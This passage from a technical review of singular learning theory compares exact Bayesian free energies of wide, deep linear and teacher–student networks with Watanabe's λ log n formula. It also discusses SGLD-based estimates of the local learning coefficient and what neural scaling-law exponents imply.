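Their theorem that estimates change little under such a truncation holds only under the narrow condition given earlier. For the sampling settings they used on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the loss's largest curvature must stay below 30. They found no measurements of this curvature for large transformers, but it was about 150 in a trained image network with 270,000 parameters. They suggest halving the sampler's effective sample size and doubling the strength of the term that holds it near the trained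 weights, which would raise the limit to 120. They also call it a weakness that the proof may need large minibatches, whereas practical samplers use small ones.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that sampling cannot distinguish the two distributions. For the estimate to equal the λ of the truncated truth, there would also have to be a gap between the modes that the data resolve and those they do not, and text may not have one. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, and the paper's examples show no sign of a gap either. For patterns that predict three tokens from three, the 28th singular value is 5.58 and the 37th is 5.05. If the spectrum has no gap, moving the cutoff changes the coefficient gradually, as in the power-law matrix, and no single truncated truth has a λ that describes the network over a wide range of n.

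## Exact free energies when parameters and data grow together

For a few models, one can calculate the free energy as d grows with n, or with d infinite from the start, and compare the result directly with λ log n.

### Infinitely wide networks with a fixed kernel

Take a network with independent Gaussian weights, scaled so that its outputs keep their size as the hidden layers widen. At infinite width, its output is a Gaussian process under the prior, so its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A fixed function of two inputs, the kernel, gives the covariances. Let B be the n × n matrix of kernel values at the training inputs, and let the labels have Gaussian noise of variance σ². The vector of labels y then has covariance B + σ²I, so

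F_n = ½ yᵀ(B + σ²I)⁻¹y + ½ log det(B + σ²I) + (n/2) log 2π

If the true function is itself a draw from the prior, the first term averages n/2. Subtracting nS, which is (n/2) log(2πeσ²), leaves

E[F_n] − nS = ½ log det(I + B/σ²)

This holds for every n, although the network has infinitely many weights.

The same formula covers a linear model with d inputs, where random-matrix theory gives the determinant when n and d grow in proportion. For the linear model used earlier, with inputs of variance 1/d and unit noise, the penalty at n = d is 0.290 nats per parameter, compared with 0.347 from the population formula, ½ log(1 + n/d). At n = 10d, the penalty is 1.178 and the population formula gives 1.199, so sampling noise matters little in this model.

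For a general kernel, let s_i be its eigenvalues under the input distribution, divided by σ². By Jensen's inequality, the penalty averaged over random inputs is at most ½ Σ log(1 + ns_i), which is the quadratic model's formula with infinitely many directions. If s_i = i^(−a) with a > 1, this sum is close to

π / (2 sin(π/a)) · n^(1/a)

for large n. With a = 2 it is (π/2)√n. The effective learning coefficient is the penalty divided by a, so it grows as a power of n forever. There is no λ for it to converge to and no range of n in which the penalty grows like log n. The test error falls like n^(1/a − 1) rather than 1/n.

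The penalty grows faster when a fixed target is rougher than typical draws from the prior. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression with power-law priors and targets* (2021) studies targets whose coefficients also follow a power law. If the ith coefficient shrinks like i^(−b), the quadratic term in F_n contributes roughly n^(1 + (1−2b)/a), which exceeds n^(1/a) when 2b < a. With a = 2 and b = 0.75, the penalty grows like n^0.75.

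Real networks have finite width. Suppose only the first H eigenvalues are present, as for a learner with H fixed hidden features, the arrangement in Watanabe's comparison of fixed and learned first layers. With s_i = i^(−2) and c = n/H², the sum is then approximately

(H/2) · [log(1 + c) + 2√c · arctan(1/√c)]

When c is small, this is (π/2)√n, the infinite-width result. When c is large, it is (H/2)(log n − 2 log H + 2), the fixed-d formula with its constant. The limit therefore depends on whether H or n goes to infinity first, and for a finite network the ratio n/H² determines which result applies. A learner with a thousand features reaches c = 1 at a million examples, or a thousand per parameter, where its penalty is about 1,130 nats. The infinite-width formula gives 1,570, the fixed-d formula with its constant gives 1,000, and (H/2) log n alone gives 6,908.

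### Deep linear networks without noise

A model with a fixed kernel cannot learn features, because the data cannot change the kernel. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) solves a model in which all layers learn. The network multiplies its input x by a series of weight matrices and has a single output, so it computes θ·x for some vector θ. The weights have Gaussian priors, the labels have no noise, and there are at most as many examples as input dimensions. The posterior consists of networks that fit every label exactly.

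The probability of the data depends on the labels only through the length of θ*, the shortest vector that fits them. The exact formula contains a Meijer G-function, a contour integral of a product of gamma functions. Under the prior, the part of θ that the data determine points in a uniformly random direction. Its squared length is, up to a constant, a product of independent chi-squared variables. One has as many degrees of freedom as there are examples, and each hidden layer contributes another with degrees of freedom equal to its width. The Meijer G-function is essentially the density of that product at the squared length of θ*. The formula holds for any depth, widths and dataset within the setting.

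Hanin and Zlokapa find that the limits of large depth, width, sample size and input dimension do not commute. If depth and sample size are both large but much smaller than the width, the posterior depends on the architecture only through

(depth × number of examples) / width

which they call the effective posterior depth. With 1,000 examples and layers 100,000 units wide, it is 0.5 for 50 hidden layers and 5 for 500. Doubling the depth has the same effect on it as doubling the number of examples.

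Suppose the θ* inferred from the labels has four times the squared length expected under a unit-scale prior. A Bayesian should then also expect larger outputs in directions that the training inputs do not cover. Without hidden layers, the posterior variance in those directions stays at its prior value, 1. According to the paper's equations, it is 1.8 for 50 layers and 3.2 for 500, and approaches 4 as the effective depth increases. Without hidden layers, the free energy is about 810 nats above the lowest value that tuning the prior's scale can achieve. This gap falls to about 380 nats for 50 layers and 80 for 500.

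If width goes to infinity first, the effective depth goes to zero and the network behaves like one with a fixed kernel. If depth grows in proportion to width while the dataset also grows, the effective depth goes to infinity and the variance reaches 4. The behavior of a "wide network" therefore depends on how depth and sample size scale.

These free energies cannot be compared directly with Watanabe's. As σ² goes to zero, the noise entropy S goes to minus infinity, so the complexity E[F_n] − nS diverges. Hanin and Zlokapa also discard a normalising factor, so only differences between architectures are meaningful. The sample size n cannot go to infinity at a fixed input dimension either, because the data determine θ completely once n reaches that dimension.

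The product of chi-squared variables can still be used with noise. Let the true function be zero, the noise variance 1, and the inputs independent with variance 1. Then K is half the squared length of θ, and its zeta function is a product of gamma functions whose first poles lie at minus half the input dimension and minus half of each width. So λ is half the smallest of the input dimension and the widths, and m is the number of these that tie for smallest.

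For one hidden layer, with N inputs and N hidden units, λ = N/2 and m = 2. For large N, the penalty computed with the population loss is

(N/2) · min over c > 0 of [log(1 + cn/N) + c − 1 − log c]

where c is the squared length of the output weights relative to its prior mean. When n is much larger than N, this tends to (N/2)(log(n/N) − 1). With N = 1,000 the network has just over a million weights, and at 100,000 examples the penalty is 1,900 nats. The limiting expression gives 1,803 and λ log n alone gives 5,756. In this singular model the formula with its constant works with ten times as many parameters as examples, because n only has to be large compared with N.

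### Nonlinear networks with as many parameters as examples

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse. *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning* (2023) proves that the free energy of a two-layer network with far more parameters than data approaches that of a generalised linear model, which applies a possibly noisy function to a single weighted sum of the inputs. In that regime the network learns only the linear part of its target.

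Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, analyse the case in which the number of samples n is comparable to the number of weights d. A "teacher" network with random weights generates noisy labels, and a Bayesian "student" is given the architecture, the prior and the noise level, but not the weights. With D inputs and one hidden layer of H units, d is about HD. D, H and n go to infinity together with H/D and n/D² fixed, so n/d is also fixed. In this limit, the free energy is n times a function of these ratios.

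Their general formula involves several unknowns, but it simplifies when the units are tanh(2x), the hidden weights have a standard normal prior and all output weights are equal. Writing r for n/d, the penalty (E[F_n] − nS)/d tends to

min over Q of { (r/2) log(1 + (g(1) − g(Q))/σ²) + ½ (−log(1 − Q) − Q) }

Q is the overlap between the weights of a student unit and those of the matching teacher unit. It is 0 if the student has learned nothing about individual units and 1 if it has found their weights exactly. The function g gives the covariance between the nonlinear parts of the teacher's and the student's outputs, so g(1) − g(Q) is the mean squared test error. The first term is the penalty for prediction error, and the second is the penalty, in nats per weight, for singling out weights that overlap with the teacher's by Q. The minimum balances the two, much as the free energy formula balances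 loss against prior volume.

For σ² = 0.1, a numerical solution has a sharp transition at about 3.5 examples per parameter. Below that ratio, Q = 0 is best. The student learns the linear part of the teacher perfectly and treats the rest as noise, so the test error stays at 0.103 even as data is added. At the transition, Q jumps to about 0.83 and the test error drops to 0.055. The error is 0.012 at ten examples per parameter.

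Before the transition, the penalty grows in proportion to n, so the effective learning coefficient does too. It reaches 1.25d, 2.5 times the regular value d/2, falls to 0.78d at the transition, and then approaches d/2 from above. The same pattern appeared in an earlier section at the switch between two regions of parameter space. Here the switch happens when the posterior learns the teacher's units.

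When the output weights differ, units with larger output weights become learnable first. Barbier and colleagues find two transitions when the output weights have two sizes, and a continuous sequence of transitions when they are Gaussian.

### How far the simulations and proofs go

Barbier and colleagues checked the predicted test errors by sampling the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients of the log-posterior to propose large moves. The networks had 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, with noise variance 0.1. The measured errors, each averaged over 12 datasets, followed the predicted curve closely.

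However, these runs started at the teacher's weights. They confirm the error of the solution with Q > 0, but that solution can persist as a metastable state below the transition, where it has the higher free energy. So the runs do not test the sample size at which the free energies cross. When sampling started from random weights and all output weights were equal, the error stalled at the value for Q = 0, and the time to escape grew exponentially with D. Training with Adam, a standard gradient method, also took exponentially long for output weights with discrete values. With Gaussian output weights, the tests were inconclusive.

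The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered systems that computes the average of log Z from averages of powers of Z. It is not a proof, and it assumes that the outputs of several posterior samples on a new input are jointly Gaussian, an assumption that held well in a test with 300 inputs. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their result is exact for one hidden layer if the activation has no quadratic component, as with tanh, and they partly prove this for a special case.

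They are more cautious about activations with a quadratic component, such as ReLU. For purely quadratic units with Gaussian weights, a rigorous result rules out recovery of individual units. But the equations, solved numerically, predict recovery when there are fewer hidden units than inputs. The two free energies differ by at most about one per cent, and numerical error could explain the disagreement.

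### Letting n/d grow

The formula for tanh units has a simple limit when there are many examples per parameter. Q is then close to 1, and g(1) − g(Q) is about g′(1)(1 − Q), where g′(1) is the slope of g at 1. The minimum lies near 1 − Q = σ²/(r g′(1)), and substituting this gives

E[F_n] − nS ≈ (d/2) log( (n/d) · g′(1)/σ² )

The coefficient of log n is d/2, which equals Watanabe's λ for this model. When a typical teacher has the same number of units as the student, the solutions are isolated points that differ only in the order of the units, so there are no flat directions to lower λ. The constants also agree for large networks, where the terms of the regular formula that contain the Fisher information and the prior density add up to (d/2) log(g′(1)/(dσ²)), the same value as in the proportional limit.

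The table compares the penalties in nats per parameter. The last column is for the simulated network size, with 20,000 weights.

| Examples per parameter | Proportional limit | Fixed-d formula with constant | λ log n alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 4.95 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.35 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 1.60 | 5.76 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 6.10 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 3.10 | 7.25 |

The fixed-d formula, including its constant, is within 3 per cent of the exact free energy once there are about ten or more examples per parameter. Below the transition it is qualitatively wrong, because it describes a student whose units already match the teacher's. The leading term alone is never close, because it omits a negative constant that grows with the network. The same is true in the linear model with inputs of variance 1/d.

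The agreement covers only terms proportional to d. The 100 hidden units can be reordered in 100! ways, which lowers the free energy by 364 nats, and the proportional limit omits this reduction. The reduction is only about one per cent of the penalty at ten examples per parameter, but it is large enough to change the posterior odds between two architectures.

With discrete weights, the two formulas do not converge. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) notes that if each hidden weight is +1 or −1, the data can provide at most log 2 = 0.69 nats of information about it. When the teacher is drawn from the prior, the penalty equals this information. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) finds that the penalty converges to log 2 per weight, so the log n growth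 never appears.

When output weights are unequal, it takes more data, sometimes much more, before the penalty grows like (d/2) log n. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) studies networks in which the output weight of unit i shrinks like i^(−β), with β > ½. At a given n, only the strongest units are learnable. Each learnable unit adds an error of order D/n, and each of the others adds its squared output weight. While the number of learnable units is still growing, the test error falls like n^(1/(2β) − 1). Summing this error over examples gives a penalty that grows like n^(1/(2β)), the same power law as for a kernel with spectrum i^(−2β). Once the last unit is learnable, the error falls like 1/n and the penalty grows like (d/2) log n.

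The change occurs at a sample size of order H^(2β)D, which is H^(2β−1) examples per parameter. For 100 tanh units, 200 inputs, β = 1 and noise variance 0.01, the weakest unit becomes learnable at about 33 examples per parameter, according to the paper's threshold condition. With ten times the noise, it takes about 320. For a given β and noise level, wider networks need more examples per parameter.

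This result also comes from a heuristic argument. The simulations match the predicted errors and overlaps, but Nguyen and Barbier started them with the learnable units already set to the teacher's values. They note that such runs cannot confirm how many units are learnable.

All these teacher–student calculations draw the true network from the student's prior. Under a continuous prior, truths that a smaller network could represent have probability zero, so the calculations leave out the extra flat directions that push λ far below d/2. They show that the proportional limit connects to the fixed-d formula for a regular nonlinear network. For a singular model, the exact comparison in this section comes from the linear network that learns the zero function.

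## Estimating the coefficient when there are fewer samples than parameters

Researchers can calculate the free energy exactly for only a few networks. For the rest, they estimate the learning coefficient by sampling weights near a trained solution and measuring how much the training loss rises. The estimate, λ̂, derives from a criterion Watanabe introduced for comparing statistical models.

### From WBIC to λ̂

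Write E^β for an average over the posterior at inverse temperature β, which is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w))φ(w). The derivative with respect to β of minus the logarithm of this posterior's normalising integral is E^β[nL_n]. Therefore

F_n = ∫₀¹ E^β[nL_n(w)] dβ

for every n and d. The integrand falls as β rises, so there is exactly one value β* at which it equals F_n, and a single sampling run at β* would give the free energy. Watanabe proves that β* log n tends to 1 for a fixed model, and defines the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion as

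WBIC = E^β[nL_n(w)], with β = 1/log n

A rough argument explains this choice. At inverse temperature β, the data count as nβ examples, so the average loss gap is about λ/(nβ). Multiplying by n gives λ/β, which is λ log n when β = 1/log n.

The argument assumes that the coefficient has already reached its limit. In the power-law model from earlier, with a million parameters and curvatures s_i = i^(−2), β* stays near ¼ as long as n lies well between the smallest and largest thresholds. At a million examples, 1/log n is 0.072, and WBIC, computed with the population loss, gives a penalty of 2,915 nats, while the true penalty is 1,566 nats.

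Even in the limit WBIC has a sizeable random error:

WBIC = nL_n(w0) + λ log n + U_n √(λ log n / 2) + O_p(1)

U_n has mean zero and tends to a Gaussian variable, and in the realizable case its variance is below 1. Relative to λ log n, the standard deviation of this error is at most 1/√(2λ log n). With λ = 10 and a million examples, this bound is 6 per cent, or 8 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 4,000 in posterior odds. Halving the percentage would take 10²⁴ examples, and the error in nats grows with n. U_n vanishes for regular models and for two-layer linear networks. If λ is in the thousands, the error is small compared with λ log n, and the O_p(1) term, which can grow with d, is the greater concern.

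Subtracting the loss at a chosen solution w* and dividing by log n turns WBIC into an estimate of the coefficient:

λ̂ = nβ (E^β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

A large network has far too many solutions for a sampler to visit. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore keep the sampler near w* by replacing the prior with a Gaussian centred there. The sampled density is then proportional to

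exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where γ sets the strength of localization. They sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeats the noisy gradient step

Δw = −(ε/2) [nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε · η

Here ε is the step size, L_m is the loss on a random minibatch of m examples, and η is a vector of standard normal noise drawn anew at each step. The sampler starts at w*. After discarding the initial steps, one averages the minibatch losses over the remaining steps and inserts the result into the formula for λ̂.

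The theory does not fully cover this procedure. Lau and colleagues show that WBIC and the free energy have the same two leading terms for the density with the Gaussian factor, but they only conjecture that the coefficient in those terms is the local learning coefficient for suitable γ. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) also point out in *From Global to Local* that convergence proofs for SGLD require the gradient of the log density to grow no faster than linearly. A linear network with N layers has a loss of degree 2N in the weights, so it violates this condition when N is 2 or more. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling in practice as an open theoretical problem.

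### What λ̂ measures at finite n

Suppose the training loss is quadratic around w*, with curvatures h_i. The sampled density is then Gaussian, and an ideal sampler gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ)

This is the earlier formula for λ(n), the slope of the penalty against log n, but with nβ/γ in place of n and the training loss in place of the population loss. So λ̂ is always a finite-temperature quantity, and it equals λ only if the slope has levelled off by the effective sample size nβ/γ. In the power-law model at a million examples, with β = 1/log n and γ = 1, the estimate is again 211 if the training curvatures match the population ones. Raising γ to 100 lowers it to 21, because the effective sample size falls by 99 per cent.

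The difference between training and population curvatures matters most when d exceeds n. In the earlier linear model with a million inputs, one output and a thousand examples, λ is 500,000, but λ̂ is almost exactly 500, because the training data limit it to n/2. In such a case λ̂ does not estimate λ(n) either.

The choice of baseline, L_n(w*), introduces another finite-temperature effect. In a regular, realizable model with weak localization, using the true parameter as w* gives an average estimate of (d/2)(1 − β) rather than d/2. At β = 1 this is zero, because the posterior then fits the training data, on average, exactly as well as the true parameter does. Using the parameter with the lowest training loss removes the shortfall in a regular model. In a singular model, the gap between the two baselines is random and can be much larger. A small β reduces the effect of any error in nL_n(w*),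 since that error is multiplied by β in λ̂, but it also lowers the resolution because the effective sample size shrinks with β.

If w* is not close to a minimum, the sampler can find weights with a lower loss than the baseline, and λ̂ can become negative. Lau and colleagues note that smaller steps or a shorter run may prevent this, but may also leave the neighbourhood unexplored. A larger γ may also help, but if it is too large, the pull towards w* overwhelms the gradient of the loss and the samples lose sensitivity to the geometry. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10.

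### Step size and length of the run

Lau and colleagues consider step size the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't spread out in the time available, and λ̂ is too low. If they are too large, the sampler becomes unstable, and λ̂ is too high or overflows. To check the step size, they compute the probability that an exact sampler would accept each step, and suggest an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They also advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow rise can mean λ̂ is seriously underestimated.

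The warning applies with particular force to models without a gap in their spectrum. For the largest linear networks in their tests, ε was 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the run had 50,000 steps. In a direction where the loss is flat, the sampler then travels only about √(50,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁸) = 0.03, whereas γ = 1 would let it spread to a distance of about 1. The length of the run therefore confines the sampler far more than γ does. In the quadratic model, direction i contributes

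½ (1 − exp(−nβh_i t)), with t = ε × number of steps

as long as γt is small. With these settings and a million examples, the power-law model would return about 7 instead of 211. The estimate would still be rising, but by only 5 per cent over the last tenth of the run, so a plot of the loss could easily look flat.

### Tests on linear networks

Deep linear networks are the most realistic models for which λ is available exactly. Watanabe made an early check on two-layer ones with six inputs, six outputs and a true matrix of rank 3, using 100 datasets of 500 noisy examples. To avoid the baseline, he compared the average loss at two temperatures, reweighting the samples drawn at the first to obtain the average at the second, and used

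λ̂ = (E^β₁[nL_n] − E^β₂[nL_n]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂)

in which nL_n(w*) cancels. With three hidden units, the average estimate was 13.44 and the exact value is 13.5. With six hidden units and 72 weights, the figures were 16.53 and 17. Watanabe attributes the differences to lower-order terms, including the log log n term in the second case, where m = 2.

The local estimator's first tests recovered known coefficients only in two-dimensional toy models. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, then tested it on random deep linear networks of up to about 100 million parameters:

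| Approximate parameters | Layers | Widths | Examples | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed the exact values closely at every size, both at the true weights and at weights found by gradient descent. Some runs failed because the sampler diverged.

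In the last two rows, the parameters outnumber the examples by roughly ten and a hundred to one, but these rows test the case d > n much less severely than those ratios suggest. Each example has between 500 and 3,000 outputs, and the labels contain no noise. Because 3,000 independent examples completely determine a noise-free linear map with 3,000 inputs, a million examples are plentiful. Without noise, the true weights are also an exact minimum of the training loss, which removes the baseline problem.

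The curvatures are also favourable. Inputs range from −10 to 10, the weights have variance 1, and a full-rank layer 1,000 units wide multiplies the length of a typical signal by about 32. Most directions that affect the output at all should therefore have curvatures far above the threshold, even for a sampler that travels only 0.03. The tests show that the sampler works in very high dimension when the network is already in the asymptotic regime, but they provide little evidence about networks that have not reached it.

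Furman and Lau also tested a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units each, and ten outputs, for a total of 800 weights, not counting biases. They varied the number of examples from 100 to 100,000. SGLD's estimates almost exactly matched those of a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset and corrects its numerical errors. Nobody knows the true λ of this network, so the agreement shows only that both samplers measure the same finite-temperature quantity. Furman and Lau acknowledge that the estimator's accuracy for nonlinear networks will remain an open question until mathematicians can derive more exact coefficients.

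### The benchmark of local sampling

Another weakness of the large tests was that they compared λ̂ at a randomly chosen solution with the smallest coefficient of any solution, which is only a lower bound on the local value. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoid this by building solutions whose local coefficients they can calculate. They start from square matrices of zeros and ones with known ranks, then apply random changes of basis between the layers, which leave the coefficient unchanged.

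Their "special" solutions are the most degenerate ones, in which every layer has the same rank as the whole product. The networks with these solutions range from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The "generic" solutions are usually less degenerate, and calculating their coefficients requires solving a sequence of integer optimisation problems, which limits those networks to about 10,000 parameters.

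The benchmark compares five samplers. Each reached an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step for each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but consistently underestimated the coefficient at special ones. The adaptive variants systematically overestimated it at generic solutions.

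One reason to prefer RMSPropSGLD is that its failures are easy to detect. When the step size is too large, its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2 by orders of magnitude. AdamSGLD's estimates get worse gradually, so the problem is harder to notice. SGLD could also produce plausible but inaccurate estimates on a small language model, where no exact value exists for comparison.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also mention a limitation of linear benchmarks that matters a great deal for nonlinear networks. In a deep linear network, λ is always half the codimension of the solution set (the number of independent directions that lead away from it). In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For the tanh network with 128 hidden units that learns the zero function, half the codimension is 64, while λ is 5.65. Linear benchmarks therefore never test the higher-order flatness that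 makes that network need so many samples to approach the limit.

### A test for the asymptotic regime

One can test whether λ̂ has levelled off without knowing λ. The simplest way is to measure it at many values of β and plot it against log β. Vaintrob's sampling experiment on the tanh network was a test of this kind, and found a steady rise. Imai's estimator provides a second check from the same samples:

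λ̂_V = (nβ)² Var^β[L_n(w)]

The estimator that Imai tested uses the variance of the loss under the posterior, so it needs no baseline. It is the limit of Watanabe's two-temperature estimator as the temperatures approach each other, and for a fixed model it tends to λ with a random error of order 1/√log n. Imai tested it on a mixture of two Gaussians with λ = 0.75. Over 1,000 simulations at each sample size, the estimates averaged 0.835 with 50 examples and 0.764 with 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Subtracting the results of two separate runs instead gave 0.777 with 1,000 examples when one inverse temperature β was twice the other. When the two values of β were only 10 per cent apart, the standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.89.

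λ̂_V is the sampled counterpart of the learning capacity C(n), and the earlier relation between C(n) and λ(n) carries over:

dλ̂/d log β = λ̂ − λ̂_V

This identity is exact for any dataset, any d and any fixed γ. The two estimators agree if and only if the curve is flat at that temperature. The table gives both estimates for models from earlier sections, using the same priors, the population loss, a million examples and β = 1/log n.

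| Model | λ̂ | λ̂_V | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 active parameters, a million idle ones | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| The same, but idle curvatures are 10⁻²⁰ | 10.0 | 10.0 | 500,000 |
| K = a²b² | 0.424 | 0.418 | 0.5 |
| Exponential spectrum, 1,000 parameters | 56 | 51 | 500 |
| Power-law spectrum, a million parameters | 211 | 105 | 500,000 |

The power-law model clearly fails the test, because one estimate is twice the other. In the exponential model the two estimates differ by only 10 per cent, which sampling error could hide, even though λ̂ is about a ninth of its limit. A wider range of temperatures would reveal the problem, because λ̂ rises by 11.5 with every tenfold increase in β. The test therefore needs to cover several orders of magnitude in β as well as compare the estimates at one temperature.

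Estimating the coefficient also requires more than one sample size. The measurement can be repeated on a random half of the data, with β doubled so that nβ stays the same. A network that fits every training example also fits every subset, so w* can stay the same. If λ̂ hardly changes, the training loss is probably a good substitute for the population loss at this resolution. In the linear model with a million inputs and a thousand examples, however, λ̂ falls from 500 to 250. At either sample size the curve is almost perfectly flat in β and the two estimators agree, but the height of the plateau depends on the number of examples and not on λ.

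A plateau that persists when both β and n change is good evidence that the local penalty grows as λ log n over that range, with the plateau value as λ. It does not determine the constant term or prove that the plateau value is the theorem's λ. In the table's second row, for example, the plateau at 10 continues far beyond the sample size of any experiment. For practical purposes, the plateau value is more useful than the theorem's λ.

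If λ̂ rises steadily, the network has not reached the asymptotic regime, and multiplying λ̂ by log n does not give the penalty. But the measured curve is still useful. Combining the definition of λ̂ with the integral for F_n gives

F_n − nL_n(w*) = ∫ λ̂ d log β

where β runs from 0 to 1, the Gaussian term serves as the prior, and F_n is the corresponding free energy. The area under the curve is the penalty for that prior, whether or not there is a plateau. Watanabe describes essentially this method, notes that it requires no asymptotic theory, and calls its computational cost huge.

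λ̂ can fall as β rises because the posterior is moving from one region to another, in which case λ̂_V is briefly very large, or because the baseline is not a minimum. Watanabe's two-temperature formula helps distinguish these explanations, because a wrong baseline cancels out of it.

If λ̂ − λ̂_V disagrees with the measured slope, something is wrong with the sampling, because the identity always holds. Minibatches are a likely cause. Suppose n is one million, β = 1/log n, the batch size is 500, and the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The random choice of batch alone would then add about 100,000 to λ̂_V. The variance has to be calculated from losses on the full dataset, or with a method that removes the batch noise.

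### Comparing networks without a plateau

Even when λ̂ is far from λ, dividing it by nβ gives the average increase in training loss over weights drawn from the sampled density around w*. In the power-law model, λ̂ = 211 corresponds to an increase of 0.0029 nats. If two networks have the same architecture and one has a higher λ̂ at the same n, β and γ, more directions in its weight space affect the loss at the resolution set by those values. Comparing λ̂ values can therefore show a change during training, or a difference between two training methods, without assuming infinite data.

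Lau and colleagues use the estimate this way for ResNet18, an image classifier whose true coefficient is unknown. They fix the sampler's settings within each set of experiments and compare only relative values. The benchmark supports this use to some extent. For each sampler, it measures how often two estimates have the same order as the exact coefficients, and the adaptive samplers preserved the order best.

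However, the errors may not cancel when networks are compared. A sampler that underestimates only at the most degenerate solutions makes them look even simpler relative to the others. Which model has the lower estimate can also depend on temperature. At an effective sample size of 100, λ̂ is 23 for the exponential model and 8 for the power-law model, but at 10,000 the values are 46 and 78. A claim that one network is simpler than another is therefore more convincing if it holds across a range of β.

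## Evidence from trained networks

The free energy formula predicts that a fixed model's test loss approaches its floor as λ/n, so doubling the data should halve the remaining error. This prediction is easy to compare with ordinary training results, but measurements of λ itself are much rarer in networks of realistic size.

### Data per parameter

Language models usually see more tokens (words or pieces of words) than they have parameters. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted a formula to about 240 training runs from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

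loss = 1.82 + 478/d^0.347 + 2,144/n^0.367

with n counted in tokens. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to nd. For a given amount of computation, the formula gives the lowest loss at about 23 tokens per parameter for a model with a billion parameters, and at about 18 for one with a hundred billion. Developers often use more data than this, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) saw about 15 tokens for each of its trillion parameters, although it uses only 32 billion of them for any one token.

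Tokens are not independent examples, however. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, found that the strongest correlation between two tokens falls roughly as distance^(−0.88) in TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and as distance^(−0.94) in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At the TinyStories rate, the correlation at a distance of 32 tokens is still a twentieth of its value for adjacent tokens. Whole documents are closer to independent. If they average 1,000 tokens, 20 tokens per parameter means 50 parameters per document. But a document carries far more information than a single label, so this count exaggerates the shortage of data.

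Image classifiers usually have more parameters than training images. ResNet-18 has 234 parameters for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and the larger ResNet-152 has about 1,200, based on the parameter counts in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). For ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, the ratios are 9 and 47.

The ratio of trainable parameters to training examples is often higher in fine-tuning, even with LoRA. A rank-8 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Updating 64 such matrices on 50,000 examples trains 84 parameters per example with LoRA and about 21,000 without it.

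### The slope of learning curves

If the error falls as n^(−a) with a below 1, then n times the error grows as n^(1−a). In the asymptotic regime, this product would stay at λ.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of several sizes on increasing amounts of web text, and fitted a separate floor for each size. The exponent a averaged 0.51. For the Chinchilla runs, fitting each model size separately gave an average of 0.41, compared with 0.37 in the joint formula above. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers in conditions where neither model size nor computation limited the loss. They predicted exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText from the statistics of the text alone, and their measured curves were consistent with both.

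| Training data | Exponent a | Growth of n × error per doubling of n |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a graph (Barkeshli) | 0.75 | 19% |
| Web text, two-layer transformers (Barkeshli) | 0.51 | 40% |
| Chinchilla runs, joint fit (Barkeshli) | 0.37 | 55% |
| TinyStories (Cagnetta) | 0.185 | 76% |
| WikiText (Cagnetta) | 0.141 | 81% |
| Asymptotic formula | 1 | 0% |

Taken at face value, every one of these curves implies that the networks have not reached the asymptotic regime. If n times the error is at some fraction of its eventual limit, and the exponent a holds until it gets there, the number of doublings of the data still needed is log₂(1/fraction)/(1−a). Starting from one per cent of the limit, a = 0.51 requires between 13 and 14 doublings, or about 12,000 times as much data, while a = 0.141 requires nearly 8 doublings. A smaller exponent requires fewer doublings because n times the error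 grows faster.

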